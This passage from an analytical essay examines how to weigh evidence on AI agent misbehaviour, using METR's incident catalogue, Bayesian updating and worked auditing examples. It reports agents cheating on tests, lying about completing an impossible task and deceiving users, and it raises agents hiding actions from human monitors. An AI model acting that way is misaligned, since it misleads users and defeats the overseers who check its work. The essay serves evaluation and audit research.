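The catalogue is good evidence of the range of misbehaviour. It is also evidence of severity, but the worst recorded incident is only a minimum. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

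The incidents also show that the problem isn't limited to one developer, since the catalogue's list of sources includes both Anthropic and OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes incidents "across all major AI companies", which the list doesn't establish. Some of the 18 incidents from METR's own tests may have involved models from Google or Meta, but the list doesn't break them down by developer.

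Rates calculated from the catalogue would be unreliable. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its tests and kept the 18 incidents that seemed most interesting in a quick, ad hoc review. If 20 of 100 cheating agents had also tried to deceive the user, and METR had kept half of those but only a tenth of the others, it would have ended up with ten deceptive incidents and eight others, raising the share with deception from 20% to 56%. The actual share in the whole catalogue is 25 of 44, or 57%, which is an equally poor guide to how often agents that overstep also deceive.

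Ranking developers by incident count would be just as misleading. Anthropic's system cards supplied seven times as many incidents as OpenAI's blog post, but that may be because Anthropic published more detail.

METR's warnings cover most of this. METR describes how it selected the incidents from its own tests, and says in the report's notes that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. But in the catalogue's introduction, it doesn't tell readers outright to avoid rates and rankings, and the chart lets them filter incidents by model, so they can easily produce a ranking.

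Futurism inferred a trend from the findings, writing that models show deceptive behaviour "as they become more advanced". The findings can't establish that trend because they are a collection of cases without a count of how often models had the opportunity to deceive. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, which 80,000 Hours cites, provides better evidence. GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for the previous model and 10% for the one before that. This is still limited evidence of a trend, since it covers only one task and the rate fell before it rose.

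### A formula for cases and datasets

The political scientists Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs (2015), in *Mixing Methods*, developed Bayesian integration of quantitative and qualitative data, a formal way to learn from datasets and cases together. The researcher writes down a causal model, gives each unknown in it a prior probability, and updates those probabilities with both kinds of evidence. The researcher weights each clue from within a case by its likelihood ratio.

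An invented example shows how this could work for AI agents. An auditor wants to know whether one agent cheated because its task was impossible. She assumes that an agent either never cheats, cheats only when the task is impossible, or cheats whatever the task, and that no agent cheats only on solvable tasks. She randomly assigns 100 runs to solvable tasks and 100 to impossible ones. Agents cheat in 10 of the runs on solvable tasks and 40 of the runs on impossible ones.

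About 10 of those 40 agents would therefore have cheated anyway, and the other 30 cheated because the task was impossible. Before she opens the transcript of the run she cares about, the odds that impossibility was the cause are 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. In the transcript, the agent wrote, before it cheated, that it couldn't solve the task. She thinks 80% of the agents that cheated because the task was impossible would write this, and 20% of those that would have cheated anyway. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4, which raises the odds to 12 to 1 and the probability to 92%. If the agent hadn't written this, the probability would have fallen to 43%.

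The auditor can also use evidence from the cases to correct the model. On these assumptions, about 26 of the 40 cheating agents should have written that they couldn't solve the task. If she reads all 40 transcripts and finds the remark in only ten, her figure of 80% was probably too high, and she should trust the clue less in every case.

A clue can be useful even when its weight is uncertain. In the article's *Supplementary Materials*, Humphreys and Jacobs describe a researcher who knows that a clue appears in 10% of cases where her hypothesis is false, but has no idea how often it appears where the hypothesis is true. If she treats every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the average is 50%. If she also starts from even odds, finding the clue raises the probability of the hypothesis to 83%. It also raises her estimate of how often the clue appears when the hypothesis is true, from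 50% to about 64%.

How much a clue helps also depends on how the data were produced. *Mixing methods*, an online chapter on the approach, works through a case in which the clue is a step between cause and effect. When researchers had assigned the cause at random, the probability that it produced the effect was 81% before anyone looked for the clue, 83% if the clue was there and 53% if it was missing. Without random assignment, the same clue gave essentially no guidance. Companies don't assign real work to agents at random, so an auditor may learn less from incidents in ordinary use than from the same incidents in an experiment.

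### Three reports or one?

Reports about AI often aren't independent, and treating them as independent can greatly change the estimated probability. Suppose an auditor starts with odds of 1 to 10 that a company's agents copied confidential files. The auditor then receives three reports that they did, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. If the reports are independent, the ratios multiply to 64 and the odds become 64 to 10, or a probability of about 86%. If all three repeat one source, the combined ratio is still 4 and the probability is about 29%.

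Often the auditor won't know which is true. The table assumes that a source reports the copying 80% of the time if it happened and 20% of the time if it didn't.

| Chance that all three reports repeat one source | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64 | 86% |
| 10% | 20 | 67% |
| 50% | 6.3 | 39% |
| 100% | 4 | 29% |

Even a 10% chance of copying greatly weakens the evidence from agreeing reports. If the claim is false, three independent sources would all get it wrong less than 1% of the time, but if two of them copied the third, all three would get it wrong 20% of the time. Agreement is therefore weak evidence until somebody has traced where the reports came from.

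The Futurism, Decoder and 80,000 Hours articles on agents' misbehaviour all rely heavily on METR's report, so a reader should count their shared findings only once.

Thirteen of the catalogue's 44 incidents involve a single model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. They are separate events, but they aren't independent, because the agents had the same training. Together they are little better than one incident as evidence about AI agents in general, though much better than one as evidence about Mythos Preview.

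The parts of METR's argument also share evidence. Eighteen of the incidents come from its capability tests, which it also uses as evidence about means. If an agent hacks its way around a test, that run is evidence both that it can break rules and that it will. METR can fairly use the run for both points, but a reader who multiplies the probabilities of means and motive as if the evidence for each were separate will get the wrong answer.

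### What an outsider can check

METR's structured argument makes it easy to find the fact a conclusion depends on, and it doesn't require readers to accept any numerical estimates. A critic who thinks agents are better strategists than METR believes can see that she disagrees with the reassuring half of the argument, and she can repeat the money-making test with a newer model.

But she can't see how much each fact counted. METR's main conclusion depends on the word "plausibly", which one reader might take as 10% and another as 60%. The introduction to 80,000 Hours' video left the word out and told viewers that models now have the means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) has the same problem. It calls the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models low but finds it "plausible" that the models had crossed the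 company's early warning threshold.

With the formula, a critic can replace any number she disputes and recalculate the probability. She can also tell whether she disagrees about the evidence or the starting odds. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 1,000 instead of 1 to 10 would reach a probability of only 6% after the same three independent reports.

Nobody has measured most of the numbers. If the true ratio for each report could be anything from 2 to 8, three independent reports would leave the probability between 44% and 98%. With inputs that vague, the formula is useful mainly for showing how little the auditor knows, and it won't settle an argument.

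Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They examined a small piece of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. The piece had seven parts that all had to hold. Treating the parts as independent, they needed 99.3% confidence in each to be 95% confident in the whole piece. They doubt that anyone could reach such levels where the parts depend on judgements about the future. They add that the requirement might be less strict where several different lines of evidence support one claim, which is how METR argues that agents are poor strategists.

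Barrett and colleagues also point out that outsiders have little reason to trust subjective probabilities they can't reproduce. They propose using language models instead of a panel of experts to estimate these probabilities. Another team could repeat that procedure, but the models might repeat the same mistake. *Safe AI* (2022) finds "no plausible justification" for relying on quantified confidence in safety engineering without strong evidence that the numbers are trustworthy. That is a fair standard for approving a product, and none of the invented ratios above would meet it.

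Neither procedure helps with evidence that never reaches the reader. Companies in METR's pilot could leave silently until they approved the use of their non-public information, so the public wouldn't have known if one had left after a bad result. Companies could also redact details, and METR noted a redaction only when it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR itself sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. The companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considers a real improvement on earlier arrangements.

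The terms have varied since then. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic removed nothing. That October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic gave six METR employees access comparable to that of its own risk assessors and let METR publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. For its November review, METR could also disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information, which would help outsiders judge how much the missing evidence mattered.

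For an audit like METR's, the structured argument is the better main method, because nobody has well-founded numbers for all its parts. The formula is most useful for one disputed step at a time, especially if somebody can measure the ratio. For example, METR counts the lack of known cases of agents making egregious attempts at long-term power in real use as evidence. How much weight this evidence deserves depends on how likely people would have been to notice such an attempt and tell METR.

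A company could estimate part of this by planting 50 staged incidents in its logs and counting how many its staff catch and report. If they catch 45, a real attempt would have had about a 10% chance of going unreported, so the absence of a report would favour "no attempt" by about 10 to 1. If they catch five, the ratio would be only about 1.1 to 1, which is almost no evidence either way. The staged incidents would have to be as hard to spot as real ones, and a capable agent might hide its actions better than the people who wrote the test.
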